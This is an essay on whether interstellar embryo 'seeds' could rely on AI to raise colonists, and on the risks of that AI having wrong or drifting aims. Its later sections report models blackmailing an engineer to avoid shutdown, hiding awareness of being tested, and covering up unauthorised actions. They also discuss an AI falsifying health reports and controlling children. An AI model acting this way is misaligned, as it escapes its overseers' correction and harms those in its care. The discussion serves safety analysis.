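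Matthew Edwards, the most persistent advocate of embryo missions, accepts that present devices do not go far enough. His *Embryo endgames*, published by Cambridge University Press, proposes letting embryos implant in preserved uterine tissue, or a substitute for it, which would connect to the machine. Edwards has written that full ectogenesis will quite likely follow soon after partial ectogenesis reaches clinics, but Alan Flake, who led the Philadelphia work, has called a full artificial pregnancy a "pipe dream at this point". Flake's caution fits the evidence better, because keeping a 23-week fetus alive does not show how to build a placenta. The rules may not loosen quickly either. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research barred scientists from growing embryo models made from stem cells to the point where they might survive.

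If someone built a complete artificial womb, the machine running it would have to adjust oxygen, nutrients and hormones, watch for clots and infections, and decide when a baby was ready for birth. It would also have to decide whether to continue a pregnancy that was going wrong. Engineers could train it for most of these tasks if thousands of babies had already gone through the same device on Earth, but so far none has.

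Hein and Baxter point out that a seed would also have to supply the newborns with microbes. They greatly overstate how many, giving ten thousand for every human cell, while a widely used 2016 estimate puts the ratio close to one to one. Babies born by caesarean section often lack some of their mothers' gut bacteria, and in 2020 Finnish researchers largely corrected this in seven babies by feeding them a tiny, screened dose of their mothers' stool in milk. A seed could carry frozen cultures for the same purpose. Its AI would have to notice if a mixture that worked on Earth failed to establish itself, but this laboratory work doesn't require an understanding of people.

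### Android parents

An early Centauri Dreams discussion of embryo ships called child-rearing at the destination "the trick". According to Hein and Baxter, Crowl and colleagues thought android parents would be enough. The androids would have bodies that could hold a child, and "a type of expertly programmed expert system, with sophisticated natural language abilities". An expert system applies rules that specialists have written for it. In 2012 the language abilities were the ambitious part, but large language models now provide them. The expertise now looks harder, because specialists in child development have no set of rules that a machine could follow. Hein and Baxter call the proposal perhaps optimistic, since nobody fully understands what other people contribute to a child's development from infancy onwards.

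The physical care is demanding too. A newborn takes about eight feeds a day, or about 2,900 a year. A robot that fed a baby safely 99.9 per cent of the time would fail about three times a year, and a choking baby can die within minutes.

Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, proposed replacing adult crews entirely with embryos and androids so that humanity could survive the worst extinctions. The philosopher Konrad Szocik objected that the children would feel no connection with a humanity that had died out. With no living witnesses to tell them its story, he argued, they would in effect be a new species. Edwards (2021), in *Space ectogenesis*, replied that the children would grow up on something like a farm, with animals, parent-like androids and a group of "sibling" colonists to give them some emotional security. Designers would test every part of this upbringing on Earth before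 the mission left, and if some infants still did badly, further births could be delayed until the cause was found.

Much of this reply depends on the tests, which probably no one could run. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Starship “Egg”*, the physician David Warmflash points out that a real test would mean having androids raise babies in isolation from all other people. He says society would not allow this, for reasons he agrees with. A full test would also take an entire childhood. Without one, the first children at the new star would be the test subjects, and delaying further births would not help them.

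### Childhood without parents

The strongest evidence on what children need from carers comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a trial that American researchers began in Romania in 2000. It enrolled 136 children, aged 6 to 31 months, who lived in six institutions. The institutions provided food, shelter and medical care, but staff worked in shifts, and each looked after a dozen or more children. The researchers randomly assigned half the children to foster families, whom the project recruited and supported. The other half stayed in the usual care, although many later left the institutions as Romanian policy changed. For comparison, the researchers followed 72 children who had never lived in an institution. The table gives each group's average scores on tests of mental development, where 100 is typical.

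| Group | At 3½ years | At 4½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Usual institutional care | 77 | 73 |
| Foster care | 86 | 81 |
| Never in an institution | 103 | 109 |

Children who joined foster families before they were 18 months old scored an average of 94 at three and a half, while those who joined after 30 months scored an average of 80. At the same age, 49 per cent of the foster children had a secure attachment to their main carer, compared with about 18 per cent of those in usual care and 65 per cent of those who had always lived with families.

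Because the children who went to foster families were chosen at random, the differences between the first two groups must be due to the care they received. The trial shows that babies need more than food and warmth, and that waiting makes the harm harder to undo. This is strong evidence against raising children in a well-equipped nursery that lacks devoted carers. The institutions failed because they had too few adults, who changed too often and had too little time for each child. An android could stay with one child day and night for years, but the trial leaves open whether a machine could be a devoted carer.

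Experiments on monkeys come closer to that question. In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants clung to the cloth dummy for most of the day, even when only the wire one gave milk. In later work by other researchers, infants with a dummy that swung did not develop the compulsive rocking common in infants whose dummy stood still. So an infant monkey can become attached to a very crude substitute for its mother, and a better substitute can prevent some of the damage. But the monkeys that Harlow's laboratory raised without mothers or playmates grew up socially abnormal, and many of the females neglected or attacked their first babies. This is worrying for a seed, because its first colonists would have to raise children without ever having seen a human parent.

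Playmates helped Harlow's monkeys considerably, which gives some support to Edwards's idea of sibling cohorts. In a human case, six Jewish orphans aged three to four came to England in 1945 from the Theresienstadt concentration camp, where they had lived together since infancy under a succession of adult carers. Anna Freud and Sophie Dann described how the children refused to be separated, shared everything and at first treated adults as enemies. They were anxious and aggressive, but they could still love, and they learned English within a year. Six children are too few to support a general rule, and even in the camp they had human nurses.

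Hein and Baxter consider a harsher thought experiment, in which a group of infants grows up without adults. As evidence that children can invent some of their culture, they cite the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language from the 1970s onwards. But those children were cut off only from language. They lived with their families and met at schools with hearing teachers, and the language became richer as younger pupils learned it from older ones. Their case shows that children who have company and care can build a language from fragments, but it gives no reason to think that infants could care for themselves. Hein and Baxter also cite the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall, who predicted that the infants would develop pathologically and the group would die out. No such group has ever existed, so this is an expert's judgement, but it is hard to see how infants who cannot feed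 themselves would survive. His prediction counts against a seed with no carers, but does not apply to one with good android carers.

Language may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and two colleagues, American nine-month-olds heard Mandarin in twelve sessions. Those who played with a live speaker learned to distinguish sounds that English does not use, while those who received the same material from recordings learned nothing measurable. In a 2014 study, however, two-year-olds learned new verbs over live video chat but not from a recording of someone else's chat. It seems to matter a great deal that the speaker responds to the child, which a machine can do.

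### What children do with AI now

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that children can learn from machines and often like them. In 2025 the World Bank reported on a six-week after-school course in Nigeria, in which secondary pupils used an AI chatbot with guidance from teachers. Pupils given a place on the course scored 0.31 standard deviations higher in the final test than those without one, a substantial gain for six weeks. In a trial by Google and the education company Eedi the same year, 165 pupils in British schools received help with mathematics. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved 76 per cent with little or no editing. Pupils helped by the AI solved 66 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, while those helped only by human tutors solved 61 per cent.

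Research on emotional support is thinner. In 2025 University of Chicago researchers reported that children showed fewer signs of anxiety when reading aloud to a robot than to an adult. Common Sense Media, an American charity, surveyed 1,060 teenagers that year and found that 72 per cent had tried AI companions. Nearly a third found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Younger children fared worse in a small University of Cambridge study of a talking soft toy, published in 2026. When one child said they felt sad, the toy misheard and replied in a cheerful tone.

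Better software may soon fix that kind of mistake. The larger difficulty is that every child in these studies already had people at home. The children had learned to speak, trust and quarrel with human beings before they met the machine, and they went back to human beings afterwards. The trials lasted weeks and measured test scores or nervousness, while parenting has to be judged by the adult the child becomes twenty years later. An experiment that raised children without a human family would answer the question, but Warmflash rightly rules it out.

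### Judgement about people, and power over them

For thawing, gestation and microbes, a machine could in principle follow procedures that doctors had perfected on Earth, with some medical reasoning for the unexpected. Parenting begins to need more than this within months of birth, when a carer has to tell whether a crying baby is hungry, ill or frightened. Later the carer faces problems that no procedure covers, such as a fight in which each child blames the other, or a boy who stops eating. A girl of fourteen might ask what happened to Earth, and whether the people who built the machine trusted machines too much, and the machine would have to give her a true answer that she could bear.

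Unlike rebuilding industry, raising children requires skill at persuasion every day. A parent comforts, distracts and bargains, holds back facts until a child is ready, and gets a frightened or furious child to act sensibly. An AI that could do this well for twenty years would understand human motives in detail and know how to influence them.

The onboard AI would also get much less correction than a mining machine, which can try again if it misjudges an ore and the metal cracks. The effects of a mistake in raising a child may not appear for decades, and the AI cannot repeat the childhood. The people best placed to notice the mistake would be those the AI had raised, but they would have no other upbringing to compare with their own.

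The onboard AI might strongly shape what children on a seed knew about Earth and thought was normal, even if it had little control over whether they grew up shy or bold. Studies of twins and adopted children usually find that the home a child grows up in has only a modest effect on adult personality. But these studies compare homes within one society, whose language, laws, schools and history the families share. Children there also learn from neighbours and from one another, and can discover at a friend's house that other people live differently. On a seed, the AI would supply nearly all of this as well as the home.

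Edwards presents this influence as reassuring. The colonists might drift away from Earth's norms, he writes, but they would at least begin with "whatever values the android guardians are programmed with". Hein and Baxter are less comfortable with it. They ask whether it would be right to imprint children with particular values, such as religious or libertarian ones, and observe that choosing not to do so also has effects. In James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, which they discuss, robots raise the first settlers of a planet and provide whatever they need. The settlers' descendants still treat all goods as free, because it has never occurred to anyone to restrict them. Nobody chose that value for them, but it followed from how the robots raised the first settlers, so an AI that tried to be neutral would still shape the society.

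Its authority would also be practical. Warmflash expects the machines to punish misbehavior, judge disputes as they become more complicated, and help the young colonists form a government. They would have to discourage natural pregnancies at first, because the colony would need the genetic variety of the frozen embryos. He wonders whether machines capable of all this would give up their position when the first generation came of age, and whether they should, since they would have thirty years' more experience of the planet. The colonists would have to settle that question using the history and political ideas the machines had taught them.

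## Would the AI that runs a seed itself be dangerous?

To take power over people, an AI needs the ability, the opportunity and a reason. The ability is hard to acquire on Earth, because the AI would have to overcome billions of adults who have governments and armies and can cut its power. On a seed, the AI would face only children for more than a decade, and it would control their air, their food and their only account of Earth. An AI with the skills of a competent engineer and a good schoolteacher could rule such a colony. The gap in ability between running a nursery and taking over a planet, which seemed to weaken the paradox, therefore protects Earth much more than it protects the colonists. Their safety would depend mostly on the AI's goals.

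### Does capability bring a drive for power?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people wrongly associate intelligence with a wish to dominate. They said humans compete for status because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, whereas machines have no such evolutionary history. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how AI could lock in the course of the future, argues that human officials always have other desires, such as survival or status, but that designers who knew how to instil goals could build an AI that pursued the intended goal more single-mindedly.

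The usual reply, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

Experiments give some support to both sides. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of one such model, which had been instructed to serve American interests. The model reasoned that it had to act because a shutdown would end its ability to serve them, which is Russell's argument. After further training, a model in the same scenario still listed blackmail as an option but rejected it as manipulative and unethical. Kutasov and colleagues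 attribute the original behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about treacherous machines. The model was capable enough to find a reason to resist shutdown, but whether it acted on that reason depended on its training.

LeCun and Zador seem to be right that capability alone does not produce a drive for power. But this is less reassuring for a seed, because its onboard AI would need some of the behaviour that worries people. It would have to keep itself running for centuries, gather raw materials on an industrial scale and copy itself. Its makers would have to train it to do all this and still let a colonist switch it off.

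### Three ways its aims could be wrong

The onboard AI might leave Earth with the wrong aims. Suppose its makers train it to run the nursery in simulation, and reward it when the simulated children are calm and healthy. They want it to care about the children, but they may get an AI that aims to keep them calm. The difference might not show until a real child has a good reason to be angry.

The AI might instead leave with the right aims and lose them on the way. Those aims could change if it rewrote its own code, made an error when copying itself onto new computers, or learned from its new surroundings.

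Finally, the AI might have the aims its makers intended, but the makers might have chosen badly. Hein and Baxter discuss a fictional example, the computer HAL in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has to hide the real purpose of the voyage from the two pilots, and keeping up the deception makes it break down. The planners had given HAL orders that it could not reconcile. A seed's makers, working fast and afraid, could make the same mistake by telling the AI both to shield the children from distress and to answer all their questions truthfully.

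Better training and testing would make the AI less likely to launch with the wrong aims. To keep those aims from changing later, the makers would want to fix them in place, but if they had chosen the aims badly, they would want the colonists to be able to change them.

### Why a seed is a hard case

AI companies today do not have to get a model's aims right the first time. They can watch for faults as people use the model, then retrain or withdraw it, as Anthropic did when it changed its safety training after Claude 4. Nobody could do this for a seed, because reporting a fault and getting an answer would take more than eight years even from Proxima Centauri. From a planet fifty light-years away, it would take a century.

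In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". His plan starts by making an AI follow instructions in situations where going rogue would fail, but the AI might behave well there only for that reason. A company can reduce the risk by limiting what its AI can do, but a seed's AI would face dangerous inputs all the time until the first children grew up, and perhaps afterwards. Its makers could not safely test how it would behave under these conditions, because a test in which the AI really could seize control would be as dangerous as the mission.

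The AI's makers could simulate the situation, but the AI might recognise the simulation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. Even if an onboard AI behaved perfectly in ten thousand simulated landings, its makers would still need to know whether it had believed any of them were real.

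The destination would also differ from anything in the AI's training. This could affect its aims as well as its competence, because training rewards can shape behavior only in the situations that training covers.

Any fault in the AI would spread as the seed copied itself, because every computer and robot it built would run the same AI or one that it had designed. If the machines kept spreading, the fault could endanger others besides the colonists. The colonists might not notice the fault, since the AI would have raised them.

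### How far do trained values carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues tested how well different kinds of training carried over to new situations. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further, then put it in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three. A token is a word or part of a word.

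| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more, but training on such similar situations still did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training this way can remove the behaviour that would warn developers of a fault without fixing the fault itself.

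The advice worked better, even though it was ordinary conversation in which the person faced the dilemma, not the AI. The model trained on it also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from such documents also lasted through later training by reward.

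For a seed, this is encouraging. Its makers could never list every situation the AI would meet, so they would have to teach it principles, and principles seem to generalise better than examples. But the scenarios were brief and set in recognisable offices, so they do not show what a model would do after a century of learning in a place with no human adults. In the sabotage scenario, the model also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, apparently because it then acted less like the character it had learned to be. This could matter for a seed, because children would probably give their android parents new names. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable, and that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved.

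*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company seven months later, is less encouraging. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Lindsey also expects people to catch fewer problems by reading a model's written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly. A seed's makers would need such methods to be mature before launch, since afterwards nobody except the AI could use them for decades.

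Some repairs do work beyond the conditions they were developed in. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults were already measurable, and nobody has a benchmark for faults that might appear after machines have spent years raising a child.

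Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. How far his worry applies to a seed depends on how much more capable than today's models the onboard AI would have to be.

### Aims that change on the way

Hein and Baxter suggest a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself, for a Philosopher probe. The program could even rewrite its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes and thereby defines its goals, so the probe could set its own goals. They ask how anyone could be sure that such a probe would not take harmful actions, and they leave this as an open research question.

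The Gödel machine has some built-in protection, because it judges every proposed change by its present formula. If the formula rewards protecting children, the machine would normally reject a change that made it indifferent to them, because an indifferent machine would protect fewer. The protection fails if the score depends on something the machine can tamper with. A machine that scored itself by counting reports of healthy children might prove that falsifying the reports would raise its score.

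Proof also has limits. Hein and Baxter discuss Löb's theorem in connection with a probe that meets a more advanced alien AI, but the theorem also matters for an AI that wants to improve itself. Write □X for "this system can prove X", and ⊢ for "the system proves". The theorem states:

If ⊢ (□X → X), then ⊢ X

If a system can prove that its proof of X would be reliable, it can already prove X. It therefore cannot prove in advance that all its future proofs will be reliable. For the same reason, an AI cannot approve a smarter successor just because the successor will act only on what it can prove.

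Hein and Baxter conclude that a weaker AI cannot in general prove a stronger one safe, which slightly overstates the theorem. The theorem rules out blanket trust, but a simple checker can still prove specific properties of a complicated program, such as that it never opens both doors of an airlock at once. The difficulty for a seed is that nobody knows how to state "is a good parent" in a form a program could check.

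The makers could forbid the onboard AI to rewrite itself. This might not limit it much, since it needs to be a competent engineer and carer but doesn't need to become ever more intelligent. They would have to let it learn, though, because the rock, the microbes and the children would all be new to it. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that learning would be harmless if an AI kept its goals separate from everything else it knew. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI's values are too, new experiences might sometimes shift them.

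Today's language models give grounds for this worry. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes their character traits as "highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly". In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened to blackmail people. Researchers have only begun to measure what causes traits to spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to calculate which pressures make a trait more common in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. An onboard AI that kept learning by reward would be under such pressures for centuries. If it were rewarded for quiet nights, it might gradually learn to discourage crying, and each month's change would be too small to notice.

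Its memory could also decay. In Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot", which Hein and Baxter describe, failing parts make an embryo ship's AI forget its mission during a 10,000-year voyage, until a backup restores its memory. Engineers know much better how to prevent such decay than how to prevent the effects of learning.

### Could an AI keep its aims for centuries?

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI could keep its aims for far longer than a seed would need. It claims that once artificial general intelligence exists, people could build institutions out of AI systems that would pursue detailed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

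Written rules are open to dispute, so the institution would preserve whole minds, either emulations of human brains or newly designed AIs, and ask them to judge new cases. These minds would be digital files, which error correction can keep intact almost indefinitely. Suppose the onboard AI takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between monthly checks. A single copy would pick up about 8,000 errors in the first month. If the seed instead carries five copies and resets every bit to the majority value at each check, an error survives only if at least three copies fail at the same bit. For any given bit, the probability of this at each check is about 10 × (10⁻⁹)³, or 10⁻²⁶. Over a thousand years of monthly checks, the chance of even one surviving error anywhere in the file would be about one in a billion. This assumes that the copies fail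 independently, so the makers would want to store them in different parts of the ship.

A perfect file does not stop a running AI from changing as it learns, so *AGI and Lock-in* also proposes checks on behaviour:

- For a novel or high-stakes decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to change, and tell it only what it needs to know.
- It could start several copies, brief them differently and have them debate, so that no single briefing settles the matter.
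- It could often return AIs that do routine work to a well-tested state.
- Other AIs could supervise those that need long memories, and block any catastrophic action.
- Many copies with different experiences could vote, which would cancel out random changes.

If some kind of experience still disturbed the AIs, the institution could keep them away from it, even if this meant halting progress in philosophy or technology. The essay concludes that an institution with so many options would more likely than not be able to practically eliminate any internal change in values it wanted to.

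Some of this would suit a seed well. An AI that ran a mine could return to a tested state every night, but an AI that raised a child would need to keep years of memories of that child. A reset would leave the child with a parent who didn't know them, and the Romanian evidence suggests that frequent changes of carer do real harm. The seed would therefore have to let its parenting AIs keep their memories and rely on other AIs to supervise them. It also couldn't keep its AI away from unfamiliar experiences, because it would be going somewhere entirely unfamiliar.

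Research on teams of agents gives a reason to doubt that supervision by copies would work automatically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which a manager and eight programmers all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so their choices showed how they weighed patients' lives against money.

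The researchers tested five Claude models, running most arrangements about thirty times. On the sepsis task, the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the largest gap. Its teams' programs caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was five points or less for the two least capable models. On another task, recommending news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a seed's makers could not predict how a team would behave by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

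Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system.

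A seed would probably have separate agents for air, water, crops and the nursery, so it could have the same problem. The remedy would give a single agent great authority, so it would be even more important for that agent to have the right aims. The experiments covered only short tasks and one company's models. They also did not test the kind of vote that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes, in which many copies answer the same question, so they are stronger evidence against supervision between agents than against voting.

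Voting has a different weakness, which is that it protects only against independent failures. If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having changed so that it answers a question wrongly, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the original AI had the wrong aim at launch, all five copies have it too, and they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Ord's calculation about planets also depends on failures being independent. Starting up a fresh copy of the original would not help either, since the original has the fault.

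*AGI and Lock-in* treats alignment as a separate, unsolved problem and suggests that people could probably solve it with enough time and effort. It focuses more on what is feasible than on what is likely. The makers of an escape seed might not have enough time. If they launched it with an AI that had the wrong aims, good safeguards against change would make things worse, because they would preserve those aims for as long as the colony lasted.

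The same is true of aims that the makers chose badly. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that a stable institution with poorly chosen, inflexible values could itself be an existential risk. It also describes an institution whose values only certain people could change. A seed's makers could apply this idea by giving the onboard AI the overriding aim of handing control to the colonists once they were adults and letting them revise its other aims. This would guard against accidental change and still let the colonists correct the makers' mistakes. It would work only if the AI had that aim at launch and the colonists grew up willing to overrule the machine that had raised them.

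## Could a seed be designed to need less AI?

Nobody on a seed could overrule the onboard AI until the first children grew up, so the seed's designers might try to give the AI less to do. They could send adults to do the work, store every plan before launch, limit what the machines can do, or put copies of human minds in charge. They could even send only instructions and leave the rebuilding to whoever received them.

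### Sending adults

An adult crew would raise the children, so the AI would not have to do the task that demands the most trust. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship with several couples, life support, a database and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, because the people could reproduce and the factory could build another ship. They prefer lighter designs because this one would weigh thousands of tonnes, could not accelerate hard and would have social problems.

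The weight depends largely on the number of people, and estimates of the smallest safe crew differ by a factor of several hundred. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews these estimates. The anthropologist John Moore, who studied how small bands of hunter-gatherers find mates, thought that 80 to 150 people could avoid inbreeding for centuries. Cameron Smith, a co-author of the review, had recommended 14,000 to 44,000, so that about 10,000 would arrive even after a disaster on the way. Smith's caution seems justified, because a ship's crew couldn't marry into neighbouring bands or move away from a local disaster, as hunter-gatherers could.

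Simulations suggest that the rules for having children matter as much as the size of the starting crew. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri, with a disaster striking 30 per cent of the crew 2,500 years after launch. Under a fixed allowance of about two children per woman, even a crew of 14,000 died out after some 1,300 years. They then let women have three children on average while the ship was less than 90 per cent full, and allowed no one to conceive once it was fuller. With these rules and limits on inbreeding, a starting crew of 98 survived in every run. When the rules banned inbreeding completely, 25 couples died out in about half the runs. The figure of 98 is a lower limit, because the program leaves out mutation, selection and genetic drift. It also assumes that some 175 generations would obey the rules.

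Hein and Baxter cite an estimate of about 100 tonnes of ship per person. At that rate, 98 people would need about 10,000 tonnes and a village of 1,000, the unit that Hein and colleagues now suggest, would need 100,000. World ships, which carry whole societies at low speed, can be far heavier:

| Design | People | Mass without propellant (tonnes) | Propellant (tonnes) | Speed (share of light speed) |
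|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzmann | 20,000 to 200,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 0.9% |
| Torus | 100,000 | 10 million | 50 million | 1% |
| Dry world | 250,000 | 200 billion | 820 billion | 0.5% |
| Wet world | 250,000 | 2.2 trillion | 9 trillion | 0.5% |

The last two designs are so heavy because they reproduce open countryside or open water, while the Enzmann ship houses people as densely as a city. At these speeds the trip to Proxima Centauri would take 420 to 840 years. Hein and colleagues do not expect any economy to afford a world ship before about 2300, which is too late for people who may have only a few years.

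Smaller crewed ships also exist only as drawings. *Project Hyperion Competition Results* (Davies, 2025) reports on a contest to design a ship for a 250-year voyage. The winner, Chrysalis, is a cylinder 58 kilometres long for up to 2,400 people. Press reports gave its travel time as 400 years, but Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) points out that this figure is arbitrary because nobody has a practical way to propel such a ship.

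Even a crewed ship would need some AI. Hein and colleagues cite a model in which a world ship must replace three parts every second to be 99.99 per cent reliable, or one every 20 seconds to be 85 per cent reliable. They conclude that no crew could keep up and that the ship would need a sophisticated AI for maintenance. This may be too pessimistic. On a ship with 100,000 people, each person would have to replace an average of between two and three parts a day at the higher rate, or one every 23 days at the lower rate. Finding the faults would still take a lot of automation, but replacing worn parts from a list is a narrow task. The AI would not have to raise anyone, and adults who understood the ship could switch it off.

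The crew could also be much smaller if the ship carried frozen embryos, because the crew would no longer have to supply all the genetic variety. Ten couples who left for Proxima Centauri in their twenties, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would arrive in their sixties with children who had grown up on the way. Women on board could carry the embryos, so the ship would not need artificial wombs. At 100 tonnes per person, twenty adults and thirty children would take about 5,000 tonnes, or 500 times the mass of a ten-tonne seed. One bad accident could kill them all, and twenty people could not master every trade that a settlement needs. But this is the lightest design in which people would raise the children.

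### Following stored plans

The makers of an uncrewed ship could give it many narrow systems and no general planner. Such a seed would have constructors and a fixed library of instructions, but not what Hein and Baxter call a designing machine, which produces new instructions. More tools would let it make more things, but only things that somebody had thought of before launch.

If the site differed from the plan, such a seed might fail without detecting the problem. For example, the local ore might contain an impurity that makes steel brittle. A furnace controller that tested for brittleness would try each stored remedy and stop if none worked. Without that test, it would pass the steel to the machine that makes airlocks, which would run correctly but produce brittle airlocks.

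If a settlement depends on 50 processes, and each has a 98 per cent chance of working at the new site, the chance that all 50 work is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A second recipe for every process would raise this to 98 per cent if the two recipes failed independently, but often they would not, because the same unfamiliar rock could cause both to fail.

The makers could send a scout first, but even at a tenth of the speed of light it would take about 46 years to reach Proxima Centauri and report back. They could instead launch many seeds to different places. Ten seeds with a 20 per cent chance each would give an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, but would require ten times the mass. The 89 per cent figure is also correct only if the seeds succeed or fail independently, and all ten would share any mistake in the library.

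Özkural's *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions* (2018) offers a compromise modelled on a mission control room. A narrow AI runs each section, and a general-purpose AI directs them, knowing what each can do but not how it does it. Even this design, the simplest of the proposal's three kinds of AI crew, includes a general planner. That planner would need less technical skill than an AI that did everything, but it would have just as much authority.

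Stored plans are also of little use for parenting, so a seed that relied on them would need adults on board. Without adults, it would build a settlement but have nobody fit to raise the children meant to live there.

### Limiting the machines

Barlow suggests that even if people could build machines as intelligent as themselves, they might prefer to make their self-replicating probes less intelligent. He also proposes limits, deep in the software, on the number of probes each factory may build and the number of generations. Every hundred years, the colonies nearest Earth would request permission to continue. If a thousand years passed without approval, all the colonies would stop building probes.

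A limit on growth would suit a seed, because a seed has a definite amount to build. A 100-tonne factory that could double only ten times would stop at about 100,000 tonnes, so a fault could not spread across the galaxy. Having the machines ask Earth would not work, though. After an AI takeover, Earth might not reply, which would stop the machines, or the misaligned AI might reply in humanity's name. The machines could ask the colonists instead, but only after the colonists had grown up.

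Capping the AI's intelligence would not protect the children, because a cap low enough to stop the AI from ruling them would also leave it unable to raise them.

Özkural would limit the AI's goals and resources instead. The proposed "semi-autonomous agent" must stay within a given region of space, a given time and a given amount of energy, and its makers must not give it open-ended goals. An AI told to survive for as long as possible might hoard its resources and never carry out an experiment. These rules make sense for the paper's science probe, since a spacecraft can measure its own position and energy use, and they would also suit the mining and building side of a seed. But an energy limit would do little to protect a child in the AI's care, because most ways of harming a child take hardly any energy. Another rule forbids the spacecraft to interfere with any intelligent beings it meets,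 which would not work for an AI raising a child, because a parent has to interfere constantly.

### Putting copied human minds in charge

Özkural also proposes a virtual crew of simulated human brains, which could use robot bodies at the destination. Their human experience, including memories of having parents, might help them understand better than other AI what people would want in a situation that nobody had foreseen.

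*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

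Brain emulation has reached insects, at least in part. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which then showed several kinds of behaviour. Eon announced this in March 2026 and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But two months later, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still put full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human emulation probably a few decades away. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons "out of reach" for now.

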